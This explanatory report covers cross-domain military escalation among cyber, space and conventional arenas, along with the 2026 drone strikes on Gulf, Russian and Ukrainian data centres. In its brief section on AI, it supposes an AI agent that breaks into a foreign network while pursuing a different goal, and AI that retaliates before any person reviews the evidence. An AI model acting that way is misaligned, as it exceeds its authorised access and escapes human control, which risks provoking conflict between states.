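# AI and Cross-Domain Escalation: Cyberattack, Outer Space and Retaliation Outside Conventional Warfare

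## What cross-domain escalation is and how AI enters into it

Cross-domain escalation happens when one side in a conflict answers an act in one arena of military operations, such as cyberspace, with an act in another, such as the air, and so intensifies or widens the conflict. Suppose hackers working for one country's army disable the satellite modems that carry orders to a neighbour's troops. The neighbour traces the intrusion to an office building and bombs it, killing thirty people in response to an attack that killed nobody. The first country must then decide whether the bombing was a fair reprisal or the first attack of a war, and it may reply with missiles, by interfering with the neighbour's satellites, or not at all.

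Strategists call these arenas domains and usually count five: land, sea, air, outer space and cyberspace. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, explains that Cold War planners largely grouped land, sea and air together as a "theatre" of operations, a region with boundaries on a map. War in orbit or in computer networks has no such boundaries, so planners began to treat each domain separately.

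What counts as crossing from one domain to another is not fully settled. Manzo, in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, gives two possible definitions. If only the platforms matter, a missile fired from the ground at a satellite crosses domains, but a satellite that manoeuvres to attack another satellite does not. If the effects matter, both attacks cross domains when the attacker aims to leave ships or aircraft without communications. The definition by effects suits cyberattacks better, since few attackers care about the computer itself. Manzo also points out that crossing domains is not new. Aircraft routinely attack ships, and nobody thinks this is inherently more dangerous than ships attacking ships. Space and cyberspace are difficult because states have little experience of war there and do not agree on what response a given attack deserves.

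### Escalation and its kinds

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, more bombing of the same sort may not be escalation, but a small change may be if the enemy considers it significant. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation. Leaders do not always know where their own thresholds lie. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, even after decades of study, American analysts could not say with certainty how Washington would react if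 someone deliberately destroyed US satellites.

Vertical escalation makes the fighting more intense, for instance by using a new type of weapon or attacking a new class of target. The United States did this in December 1972 when it sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict's scope, usually geographically. Iraq tried this in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel during a US-led coalition's air campaign against Iraq.

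A move into another domain doesn't fit neatly into either vertical or horizontal escalation, and writers disagree about how to classify it. Mallory calls it "lateral" and keeps "horizontal" for drawing in new regions or countries. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, in *Back to the Brink*, counts a change of domain as horizontal. Morgan and colleagues remark that the first attack on satellites or computer networks might be both vertical and horizontal, and they consider the labels less useful than asking how an escalation came about and what the side that escalated wanted. Their view seems right here, because bombing the hackers' office introduces a new weapon, a new class of target and perhaps a new country's territory, and labeling it vertical or horizontal doesn't help predict what the hackers' government will do next.

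People usually picture escalation as a ladder. The strategist Herman Kahn drew one in 1965 with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved nuclear weapons. *Dangerous Thresholds* objects that nobody climbs a ladder by accident, and instead compares escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcomes at the bottom. Going partway down may help the traveller get across, but the footing is poor and climbing back up is harder than going down.

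Mallory sketches one route down such a slope. It begins with a campaign of online trolling, after which proxy fighters cross a border and a state sponsors a terrorist attack. Next, the aggressor "blinds" US satellites to hide the mobilisation of its forces. Conventional war breaks out, followed by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. One side then destroys the satellites that give early warning of missile launches, special forces raid the enemy's weapons of mass destruction, and someone uses a nuclear weapon. This nine-step path is hypothetical, and no conflict has followed it to the end. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) also give reason to doubt the early steps. They use "cross-domain escalation" narrowly, to mean answering a cyber incident with physical force, and expect states to choose it only in rare circumstances because cyber operations have limited power to harm an opponent.

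The remedy for an escalation depends on how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly and expects to gain by it. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the state responsible does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces pushed north into North Korea, and China entered the war. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Later work in Chinese records suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, far south of the Yalu river on the Chinese border. Historians had long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu provoked China. A modern version might begin with spying. Acton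 (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake an intrusion meant only to collect information for an attack on its nuclear forces.

Escalation is accidental when nobody in charge intended the act. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Morgan and colleagues also count as accidental those cases in which forces misunderstand or disregard their leaders' intentions.

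In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two other states against each other. Cold War strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. None ever did, and many analysts dismissed the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts a minor example from 2016. A website published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry said the story was fiction, and the matter ended there.

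In an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Johnson classes accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation as unintentional. The label fits the two states that end up fighting, but in catalytic escalation a third party may have planned every step. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds that few wars in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation.

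### Strategic stability and firebreaks

Nuclear war is the outcome that worries people most, and the standard term for safety from it is strategic stability. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wan (2026) uses the term narrowly to mean the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces.

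Crisis stability concerns first use. It fails when each side fears that the other is about to strike and believes that its own weapons may not survive. Waiting then looks more dangerous than firing, even to a government that wants no war, and each side's preparations give the other more to fear. Arms-race stability concerns build-ups over years. A state that doubts its forces would survive a first strike builds more of them, which its rival may see as a threat. Arms-race stability is now weak. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

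Governments often use "strategic stability" much more broadly than scholars do, to mean an absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers or peaceful relations in general. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), which compares national interpretations, calls the scholars' definition one of the narrowest available. According to Liu's *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*, the complaints against the United States in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) on "global strategic stability" included the expansion of its alliances, its planned Golden Dome missile defences and its sharing of nuclear technology. In November 2026 the White House announced that Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had pledged at a summit in China to maintain strategic stability, according to *Белый дом* ("White House", 2026), a report by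 the Russian state outlet RT. The three leaders may not agree on what would violate that pledge.

A firebreak is a widely recognised line between kinds of force that states hesitate to cross. The most familiar one separates conventional from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) examines how the great powers see one another's versions of that line, and how conventional strikes on a homeland might turn a war nuclear. Wan thinks the line is eroding, partly because nuclear and non-nuclear forces increasingly share systems, which specialists call entanglement. Quoting a 2022 US policy review, Wan adds that states lack the common experience and established norms that could support a firebreak in the newer domains.

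### Deterrence, attribution and thresholds

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that an act will leave it worse off than restraint would. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response, such as bombing an adversary's bases if it disables satellites. Deterrence by denial removes the benefit of attacking, for instance by keeping spare satellites so that an attack on any one of them is pointless. Cross-domain deterrence, in the sense of threatening a response in a different domain from the attack, is usually deterrence by punishment, but it doesn't have to be.

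Mallory prefers denial wherever it is feasible, since punishment requires the defender to keep coercing the attacker. Morgan and colleagues add that threats of punishment are less effective when the attacker cares more about the outcome than the defender does. An attacker with high stakes will endure more pain, and may doubt that a less committed opponent would accept the consequences of inflicting it. Neither denial nor punishment deters inadvertent escalation, because a government that does not know it is about to cross a threshold has no reason to reconsider. It needs information about the threshold before a threat can deter it.

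Punishment requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Mallory observes that aggressors therefore work through proxies to create doubt about who is responsible and to use up the time the victim has to rally support for a response. The victim must often convince its allies and its own public, as well as itself, of who was responsible. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* notes that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all blamed Moscow for the cyberattack on Viasat's satellite network in February 2022.

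Denial also depends on attribution, though less. A patched computer or a spare satellite works against any attacker, but a defender who wants to stop an attack by destroying the equipment behind it has to know whose equipment it is, and a mistake starts a fight with a bystander. The worst case is what the Modern War Institute article calls a "double-sided" catalytic attack, in which a hidden party strikes two rival states and convinces each that the other did it.

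Even when the attacker's identity is certain, a threat deters only if the adversary can understand it. Manzo draws on the Cold War theorist Thomas Schelling, who argued that threats are easier to believe when the response is visibly connected to the offence. That connection may be hard to see across domains. In Manzo's example, an adversary attacks the American satellites that watch its territory, and the United States responds by striking the adversary's air defences. American planners would consider this proportionate because, without the satellites, they need to send reconnaissance aircraft, which cannot get through unless the air defences are down. The strike would restore the surveillance the attack took away, which makes it denial rather than punishment. But the adversary may have only jammed a few satellites without damaging them, and its homeland is now being bombed. If it did not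 understand the American reasoning, it would have dismissed the threat as illogical beforehand and would see the strike as arbitrary and escalatory.

If the two sides had shared a sense of thresholds, the adversary would have known before it interfered with the satellites that bombing was a likely response, though it might still have called the bombing an escalation.

### Where AI comes in

AI can enter such a chain of events at its start, as a target. The most capable systems depend on large data centres. A state may want to bomb or sabotage the centres used by an enemy that fights with the help of AI, or by a rival that seems close to a decisive lead in it.

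AI can also aid cyberattacks by searching software for flaws and writing the code that exploits them. This may let more states and groups carry out serious attacks and leave defenders less time to respond.

Military AI systems use satellite images and communications, which gives an enemy more reason to attack the satellites. AI that steers a satellite may also make a manoeuvre that another state misreads.

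After an attack, AI may advise the target's leaders on who struck them and how to respond. It may also respond automatically, before any person has looked at the evidence.

Finally, AI may take actions that nobody ordered. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools, might break into a foreign network while pursuing a different goal. The victim could then blame a government whose leaders do not yet know about the break-in.

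## How retaliation moves from one domain to another

A government that decides to answer an attack must also choose a domain for its response. Often it can't respond in the domain where it was attacked, or would gain little by doing so, even though that seems the natural choice because the attacker will recognise the response as retaliation.

The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to respond with one of its own. A bomb that can destroy a hangar can also destroy a munitions factory, but a cyberattack works only if the attacker already has access to the target network and code suited to it. Borghard and Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet spread to computers around the world but did damage only at the Natanz enrichment plant, because its makers had reportedly written it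 for the model of Siemens controller used there. Such preparation is slow, and a defender who discovers the weakness can sometimes close it in minutes. Planners at US Cyber Command estimated in 2009–10 that finding and pinpointing a target made up the first 90 per cent of the work. *A Cyber Operations Defence of the 'Soft' Sciences*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that a victim who wants to respond quickly needs diplomatic, economic or military means instead. States have so far been reluctant to use them.

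A state that can retaliate in kind may still see little point in doing so. Manzo imagines that China destroys an American satellite and the United States destroys a Chinese one in return. If Chinese forces depend less on satellites than American forces do, the exchange leaves the United States worse off, and Washington will look for a target that matters more to China. Manzo was writing in 2011, when China had far fewer satellites than it has now. Attackers reason in the same way. A country that cannot destroy American submarines may still be able to attack the satellites and networks that support them.

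The need for secrecy can also push retaliation into another domain. A state that attacks through a hidden flaw in a rival's network risks revealing the flaw, which the rival can then repair. A government with a valuable route into an enemy's air defences may therefore save it for a war and answer today's provocation with sanctions or an air strike. But *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) points out that when war looks likely, states are tempted to use short-lived tools before they stop working.

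### Winning and warning

The political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke have studied these choices for over a decade and collected their findings in *Elements of Deterrence* (2024). They regard cross-domain deterrence as ancient. In *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2016), they write that Sparta tried to deter Athens with an army while Athens tried to deter Sparta with a navy. The term itself is recent and seems to have come out of US Strategic Command around 2010. Cold War theorists based their ideas on using nuclear threats to prevent nuclear attack, which Lindsay and Gartzke treat as a special case in which the threat and the offence match.

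Military forces can serve to win a fight or to warn an adversary before one starts. A warning makes the adversary understand what you will fight over and how hard, so that the two of you can strike a bargain instead. Few forces are equally good at both. Aircraft are deadly against an army in the open, but they can leave as fast as they came, so an adversary may doubt that they will be there when needed. Soldiers stationed near a border may suffer more in stopping an invasion, but they can't easily get out of its way, so their presence is a more believable sign that their country will fight. Cyber operations help with winning because the enemy doesn't know about them, which also makes them nearly useless for warning. Nuclear weapons are good for warning because everyone understands the threat, but nobody expects to win much by using them.

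A choice of weapon is also a political choice. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare it to choosing weapons for a duel. Rivals who pick pistols accept that one of them may die, while rivals who pick rapiers may agree to stop at first blood. A government that answers malware with missiles changes how much harm the dispute could cause, whatever message it meant to send about the original offence.

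Lindsay and Gartzke also try to explain why so much hostile activity now takes place in cyberspace. When a threat makes one kind of attack too dangerous, a rival "designs around" it. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain, so Germany tried to defeat the Royal Air Force and leave the fleet exposed, and when that failed it turned to submarines. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that hacking and other harassment short of war are similarly common because deterrence works against anything worse, so disruptions are more frequent but less harmful. This is a reasonable reading of relations between the great powers since the Cold War, but it is hard to test, because a rival that is deterred and one that has no interest in attacking both refrain from serious attacks. They acknowledge, however, that technology may create a move that no declared policy covers, and that a government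 improvising its response may miscalculate.

### Judging an attack by its effects or its means

Improvising retaliation is hard because there is no agreed scale for how severe different attacks are. During the Cold War, Manzo writes, governments broadly accepted a ladder that ran from conventional weapons through chemical and biological ones to nuclear ones. Nobody has settled where a jammed satellite or a corrupted database belongs on this ladder, and experts are less certain about the effects of such attacks than about the effects of bombs.

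Views on what makes retaliation in another domain proportional differ within governments as well as between them. James Miller, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2011 that the United States might answer an attack on its satellites with "necessary and proportional responses outside of the space domain". Planners in different branches of the armed forces can't prepare such a response until they agree on what would make it proportional.

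Manzo proposes judging attacks by their real-world effects, in whatever domain those effects appear. A government learns very little from the fact that a conflict has entered space or cyberspace, because an attack there may be minor or severe. By this test, jamming that delays a few messages deserves a mild response, but force might be justified if jamming leaves a fleet unable to find an approaching enemy.

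His own examples show that the test is hard to apply. Suppose that China dazzles American satellites with lasers during a crisis, and the United States responds by hacking the computers China uses to track objects in orbit. Americans could call the response proportional because it destroys nothing and affects only a system China was using for the attack. China could object that the United States had extended the conflict into cyberspace. Chinese officials might even think the regime's survival was at stake if they did not distinguish between intrusions into military networks and intrusions into networks that support domestic security. Timing also matters, because an attack on satellites that both sides would expect in wartime could start a war if it came during a crisis.

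Manzo concedes that states may never agree on a common scale. In that case, he suggests, Washington could admit that it does not know how it would react to attacks on satellites and networks, and rely on that uncertainty to deter attackers. But an adversary might take the admission as a sign of fear and conclude that threatening such attacks would win concessions.

Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, find the same reliance on effects in American policy and consider it incomplete. If only effects mattered, the United States should often answer a cyberattack with physical force, because it would work better than hacking. But the line between hacking and physical force may be becoming a "focal point" that would work much like a firebreak. A state that crosses it can appear to be escalating even if its missile does the same damage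 as the enemy's malware. This possibility is consistent with surveys, cited by Healey and Jervis, in which Americans favoured milder retaliation for cyberattacks than for physical attacks with the same impact.

This objection seems right as a prediction of how governments will react. A missile strike is obvious, while the effects of a cyberattack may take weeks to establish, and each side will measure them in its own favour. Effects still matter a great deal, and no government would ignore a cyberattack that killed thousands just because nothing had exploded. But a government that matches the effects of an attack so that its reply won't look like escalation is relying on the enemy to judge those effects equal too.

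### Wormhole escalation

Manzo wants to repair the escalation ladder, but Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, doubts that conflicts between nuclear powers will follow one. Hersman argues that Kahn's ladder relied on opponents sharing an idea of what was proportionate and how deterrence worked. Hersman instead compares escalation to a wormhole, a shortcut between distant regions of space, because a conflict can pass suddenly from hostile acts below the level of conventional war to a crisis involving nuclear weapons. Mallory's nine-step path also skips thresholds, but it includes a conventional war, which wormhole escalation may bypass.

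Disinformation could spread a conflict from one domain to another. A hostile state might use AI-generated video and networks of false accounts to persuade another country's public that its leaders, or the system through which they control nuclear weapons, can't be trusted. Even without military action, those leaders may fear that they are losing the ability to govern in a crisis, a harm they would expect from a major attack. Hersman also sees danger in a conventional war between nuclear powers, where one side may attack sensors that both support ordinary fighting and warn of nuclear attack.

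A smaller nuclear power, with few weapons and little territory, may believe that if it doesn't fire first, it won't be able to fire at all. It may also take more risks because it expects a larger power to step in. In 1999, after Pakistan tried to seize territory in the Kargil district of Kashmir, its prime minister insisted on meeting President Clinton, and American diplomacy gave both sides a way out. Hersman welcomes such interventions but worries that states will come to rely on them and that the larger power could one day be pulled into the war.

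Hersman's best recent case is the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019. After a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, false stories about it reached more than 2.8 million Facebook users. The two air forces then bombed each other's side of the border and fought in the air, and the countries could not agree afterwards on whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. The crisis shows how badly disinformation can confuse events, but the confusion did not lead to nuclear war and may even have helped prevent one. Hersman acknowledges that incompatible accounts of the fighting seem to have let each government claim victory and stop.

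No conflict has yet escalated through a wormhole, so the idea remains a hypothesis. Lindsay and Gartzke take constant low-level harassment as a sign that deterrence is holding at higher levels, but Hersman thinks the harassment may itself bring on a strategic crisis, even as conventional war becomes less likely. Which of them is right depends on whether hacking and disinformation can do the kind of damage that governments currently associate with war. Peczeli (2025) argues that Cold War models of escalation were linear and mostly vertical, and that attempts to confine escalation to one theatre or domain are unlikely to succeed.

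### A worked example

Hostilities can also grow gradually, through replies that each side considers fair. The example below and its numbers are made up for this report.

Suppose two states attack each other in turn, and a single number measures the harm from each attack. The state attacked perceives the harm as p times its true size and responds with a fraction r of the harm it perceives. Each response is therefore k = p × r times as harmful as the attack before it, and after n responses the latest is kⁿ times as harmful as the first attack.

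| | First blow | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.3, r = 1 (k = 1.3) | 10 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| p = 1.3, r = 0.7 (k = 0.91) | 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

When r is 1, each side returns exactly what it believes it received. Neither means to escalate, yet the fifth reply is about 3.7 times the first blow. When each side returns only 70 per cent of what it perceives, the fifth reply falls to about 0.62 of the first blow. The exchange stays level when r equals 1/p, or about 0.77, so both governments must return almost a quarter less than they believe they received to keep it from growing. If one side keeps replying with r = 1, the other can still shrink the exchange by returning less than about 59 per cent of what it perceives.

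Crossing into another domain probably raises p. The attacker may count only the computers it disabled, while the victim also counts the ships that lost contact and the operation it had to cancel. The victim may also react to what it fears will come next. Healey and Jervis note that in cyberspace it is hard to tell an attack from espionage, defence, or preparation for a later attack. Some losses also can't easily be valued in money. RUSI cites a 2010 study in which Iranians considered a hypothetical deal to give up their country's nuclear programme. Adding a $40 billion payment or the threat of sanctions angered those who saw the programme as intrinsic to Iran's status and independence, and made them less likely to accept. An outsider who valued the programme in dollars would have badly misjudged p. But p may be below 1 if an attack is covert and reversible and the victim hardly notices it.

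The fraction r falls when a government can't be sure who attacked it or has no suitable weapon. RUSI adds that governments anxious to save face may hide a cyberattack against them, which frees them from having to retaliate. r can rise above 1 when leaders want to teach the attacker a lesson or end the conflict with one heavy blow. The record within cyberspace suggests a k fairly close to 1. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of cyber incidents from 2000 to 2014 in which most escalation was mild, with replies typically within one step of the original incident's severity. The survey doesn't cover replies outside cyberspace, where p is harder to guess.

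There is no reason to expect k to stay constant. Healey and Jervis describe the two possibilities as negative feedback, which pushes a disturbed system back towards where it started (the bottom row of the table), and positive feedback, which drives it further away (the top row). They think that cyber operations have mostly had a dampening effect in the relative peace since 1991, but that an acute crisis could reverse that effect.

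The model leaves out a good deal, including bargaining and domestic politics. It treats states as if they fought to repay harm, when they usually fight to get something. Lindsay and Gartzke describe limited conflict as a form of negotiation under the threat of a larger war. An attack can show how much one side cares about the dispute, and the other may then give way, however large k is. Leaders also answer to people at home. An Indian election was approaching during the 2019 crisis, and a government in that position may have to respond to the harm voters believe the country has suffered.

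Fixed thresholds are another problem, because the model's numbers change smoothly while governments' responses often change abruptly. A government might ignore fifty intrusions and go to war over the next because it killed someone. Healey and Jervis doubt that states answer each attack with one of their own, and expect them to act on grievances built up over years. Finally, putting all harm on one scale assumes away the problem that Manzo describes.

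### Whether more domains mean more danger

Each new domain can make a conflict more likely to escalate, because it adds targets, attacks that might be misjudged and ways around a deterrent threat. But it also gives governments more ways to answer an attack without killing anyone.

In June 2019, after attacks on oil tankers and the shooting down of an American drone, President Trump prepared to bomb Iran. He called off the strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis call this effect "pressure release", and they cite reporting that Iran's supreme leader also blocked large direct retaliation against the United States while allowing cyber operations to continue.

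Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way to avoid war. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarises survey experiments in which people chose from a wide range of responses to a military crisis. More often than not, those who chose cyber options did so to calm the conflict. Survey respondents don't have to answer for dead soldiers, so the Iranian case is stronger evidence. The president was about to order an air strike, and the cyberattack replaced it.

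If a cyberattack is cheap enough, and can be carried out with little enough bloodshed, to replace an air strike, a government may also use one when it would otherwise have done nothing, adding another attack to the conflict. Healey and Jervis fear that leaders who believe a little hacking is stabilising will assume that more is better.

The direction of the move also matters, because answering malware with bombs raises the level of violence, while the reverse lowers it. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases of bombs answering malware by 2019: American drone strikes against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas's hackers in 2019. Neither set off a wider war, but both targets were armed groups with little capacity to hit back harder, so these cases are a poor guide to how a state would respond.

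The argument that escalation is unlikely is weakest for a severe crisis between major powers, and no such crisis has yet occurred with today's cyber and space weapons. Healey and Jervis quote Miller, the Pentagon official who had promised proportional responses in 2011, as saying that the incentives to begin any military conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Such an attack could cripple the other side's forces while killing few people or none, and a side that waits may lose the chance to launch it. A president who wants to avoid a war may choose a cyberattack because it kills nobody, and a general who expects war the next day may recommend a cyberattack for the same reason.

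## Data centres and undersea cables as wartime targets

Some of the most damaging attacks on computing in 2026 used drones rather than malware. Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf in March, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's. Data centres are buildings full of networked servers, and a fairly small number of these buildings keep whole countries' banks, shops and ministries running. By Manzo's distinction, bombing one is an ordinary air attack if attacks are classified only by the platforms involved, but an attack on cyberspace if they are classified by their effects.

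### Why data centres are exposed

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published in October 2026, attributes the vulnerability of data centres to their size, their fixed location and the interdependence of their parts. The average data centre has covered about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), and those that train and run the most capable AI can be far larger. Developers first planned the Stargate campus, an AI complex in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to cover ten square miles. Most data centres stand above ground and are hard to hide. They also can't be moved when danger approaches, unlike the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026.

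An attacker can shut down a data centre without hitting its servers by damaging the power or cooling equipment in the same complex. Servers stop without electricity and soon overheat without cooling. According to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. In the Gulf, water from the systems that put out the fires caused further damage.

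Replacing a data centre's equipment can be harder than repairing the building. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, has three supercomputers that run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia can't easily buy more of. Amazon, which faces no such restriction, has promised to replace its damaged equipment in the Gulf.

Air defences help only where there are enough of them. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too few for a country its size.

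### How redundancy works, and how it fails

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a data centre. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides each region into "availability zones", each with its own buildings, power and cooling. The zones are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two of them, but close enough for a bank to keep an up-to-date copy of its accounts in a second zone. If the first zone fails, the second takes over, and the bank's customers may not notice.

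Spreading a service across several data-centre zones works well when the zones fail independently. If each of three zones has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action at a given moment, the chance that all three are out together is 1 in a million. That calculation no longer holds if drones attack all three on the same night, because the failures then have a common cause.

Spare capacity also limits how many sites a company can lose without cutting service. Suppose a company has six equal sites and uses a fraction u of each one's capacity. After it loses m sites, the others can carry the whole load only if u is no more than 1 − m/6. The company can use up to 83 per cent of its capacity if it plans for the loss of one site, but only 50 per cent if it plans for the loss of three, which means paying for twice the hardware it needs on a normal day.

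Yandex regularly practised for the loss of a site by shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the others, according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. After the third Ukrainian strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, which one analyst took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. Competitors had little to spare either. Customers already occupied nearly 90 per cent of Russia's available cloud resources, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited by the Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026).

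A service can't resume without its data, even with enough spare servers. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex eventually restored 97.16 per cent of the customer data in its cloud. The company blamed the permanent loss of the rest on wrecked equipment and on customers who had made no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The missing 2.84 per cent could amount to about 100,000 terabytes.

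Data may be safest when a country keeps copies abroad. Ukraine stores critical data on servers in allied European states, which has limited the damage from Russian strikes. Distance helps protect these copies, and a Russian missile could destroy them only by hitting a country with which Russia is not at war. Russian policy, by contrast, requires companies to store data in Russia.

### The Gulf strikes

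The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March its Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, starting fires and cutting power. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an early legal analysis from Just Security, cites reports that a drone had landed near the Bahraini building, and it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centre or something else.

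People in the UAE could not use banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other regions, and its UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security says it is unclear how bombing a building could reveal that. A more likely explanation is that Iran suspected American forces of using the sites and attacked for that reason.

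Most of Amazon's customers eventually resumed work elsewhere from backups, but some data was never recovered. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged facilities. Meduza, citing the same Amazon status page, reports instead that everything in one UAE zone and all of the Bahraini zones was lost, and that recovery in two other UAE zones was unfinished six months after the strikes. In both accounts, damage to a few buildings caused data loss that Amazon's redundancy, designed for ordinary accidents, did not prevent.

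The strikes also changed what companies and governments were willing to build. Insurance for data centres in the Gulf became more expensive. Iran had threatened the Stargate campus by name, and by September the UAE was reportedly reviewing the plan for it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run clusters of data centres in the region, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that any of them can credibly promise customers that the disruption will not recur.

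### Iran's threats to cables

In October, during a pause in the fighting, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed. Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) then quoted two anonymous senior Iranian security officials, who gave few details. One said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs to prolong the disruption. Yadollah Javani, a senior figure in the Revolutionary Guards, said publicly that Iran could target seven cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz if anyone attacked Iranian infrastructure. Reuters also reported that the warnings extended to data centres and AI facilities linked to the United States.

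These threats are cross-domain deterrence by punishment, in which Iran would cut internet cables if its power stations were bombed. But most of the harm would fall on countries that had not done the bombing. Undersea cables carry around 99 per cent of the world's internet traffic, yet less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography. Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, however, depend entirely on cables there for their international connections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*. The threat might not deter Washington, because carrying it out would barely affect the American internet. The Gulf governments have more reason to worry, and Iran may hope that they will press Washington to hold back.

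Cutting the cables would also make attacks on data centres more damaging. After the March strikes, Amazon's customers recovered by using copies in other regions. If a Bahraini bank's local servers burned and its only cable routes were also cut, it could reach a copy in Europe only over much slower satellite links, if at all.

Iran may have done more than threaten undersea cables. The Jerusalem Post relays a Financial Times report that Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, had tracked at least four ships behaving oddly near cables in the Gulf of Oman. Three were oil tankers under American sanctions, and the fourth was a small Iranian fishing boat that lingered near two cables between 21 and 26 October. Windward thought the ships were mapping the cable routes, or laying charges or mines while their tracking signals were off. Loitering is weak evidence of either, since ships slow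 down or circle for many reasons, though Windward says these ships sailed normally until they reached the cable corridors. When the article appeared on 8 November, the cables were under threat but undamaged.

### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's energy industries when Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) lists damage to at least six Ukrainian data centres and to equipment belonging to the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers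 a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Moscow said that the sites supported Ukraine's armed forces, and the Russian defence ministry described the strikes as a "digital detox".

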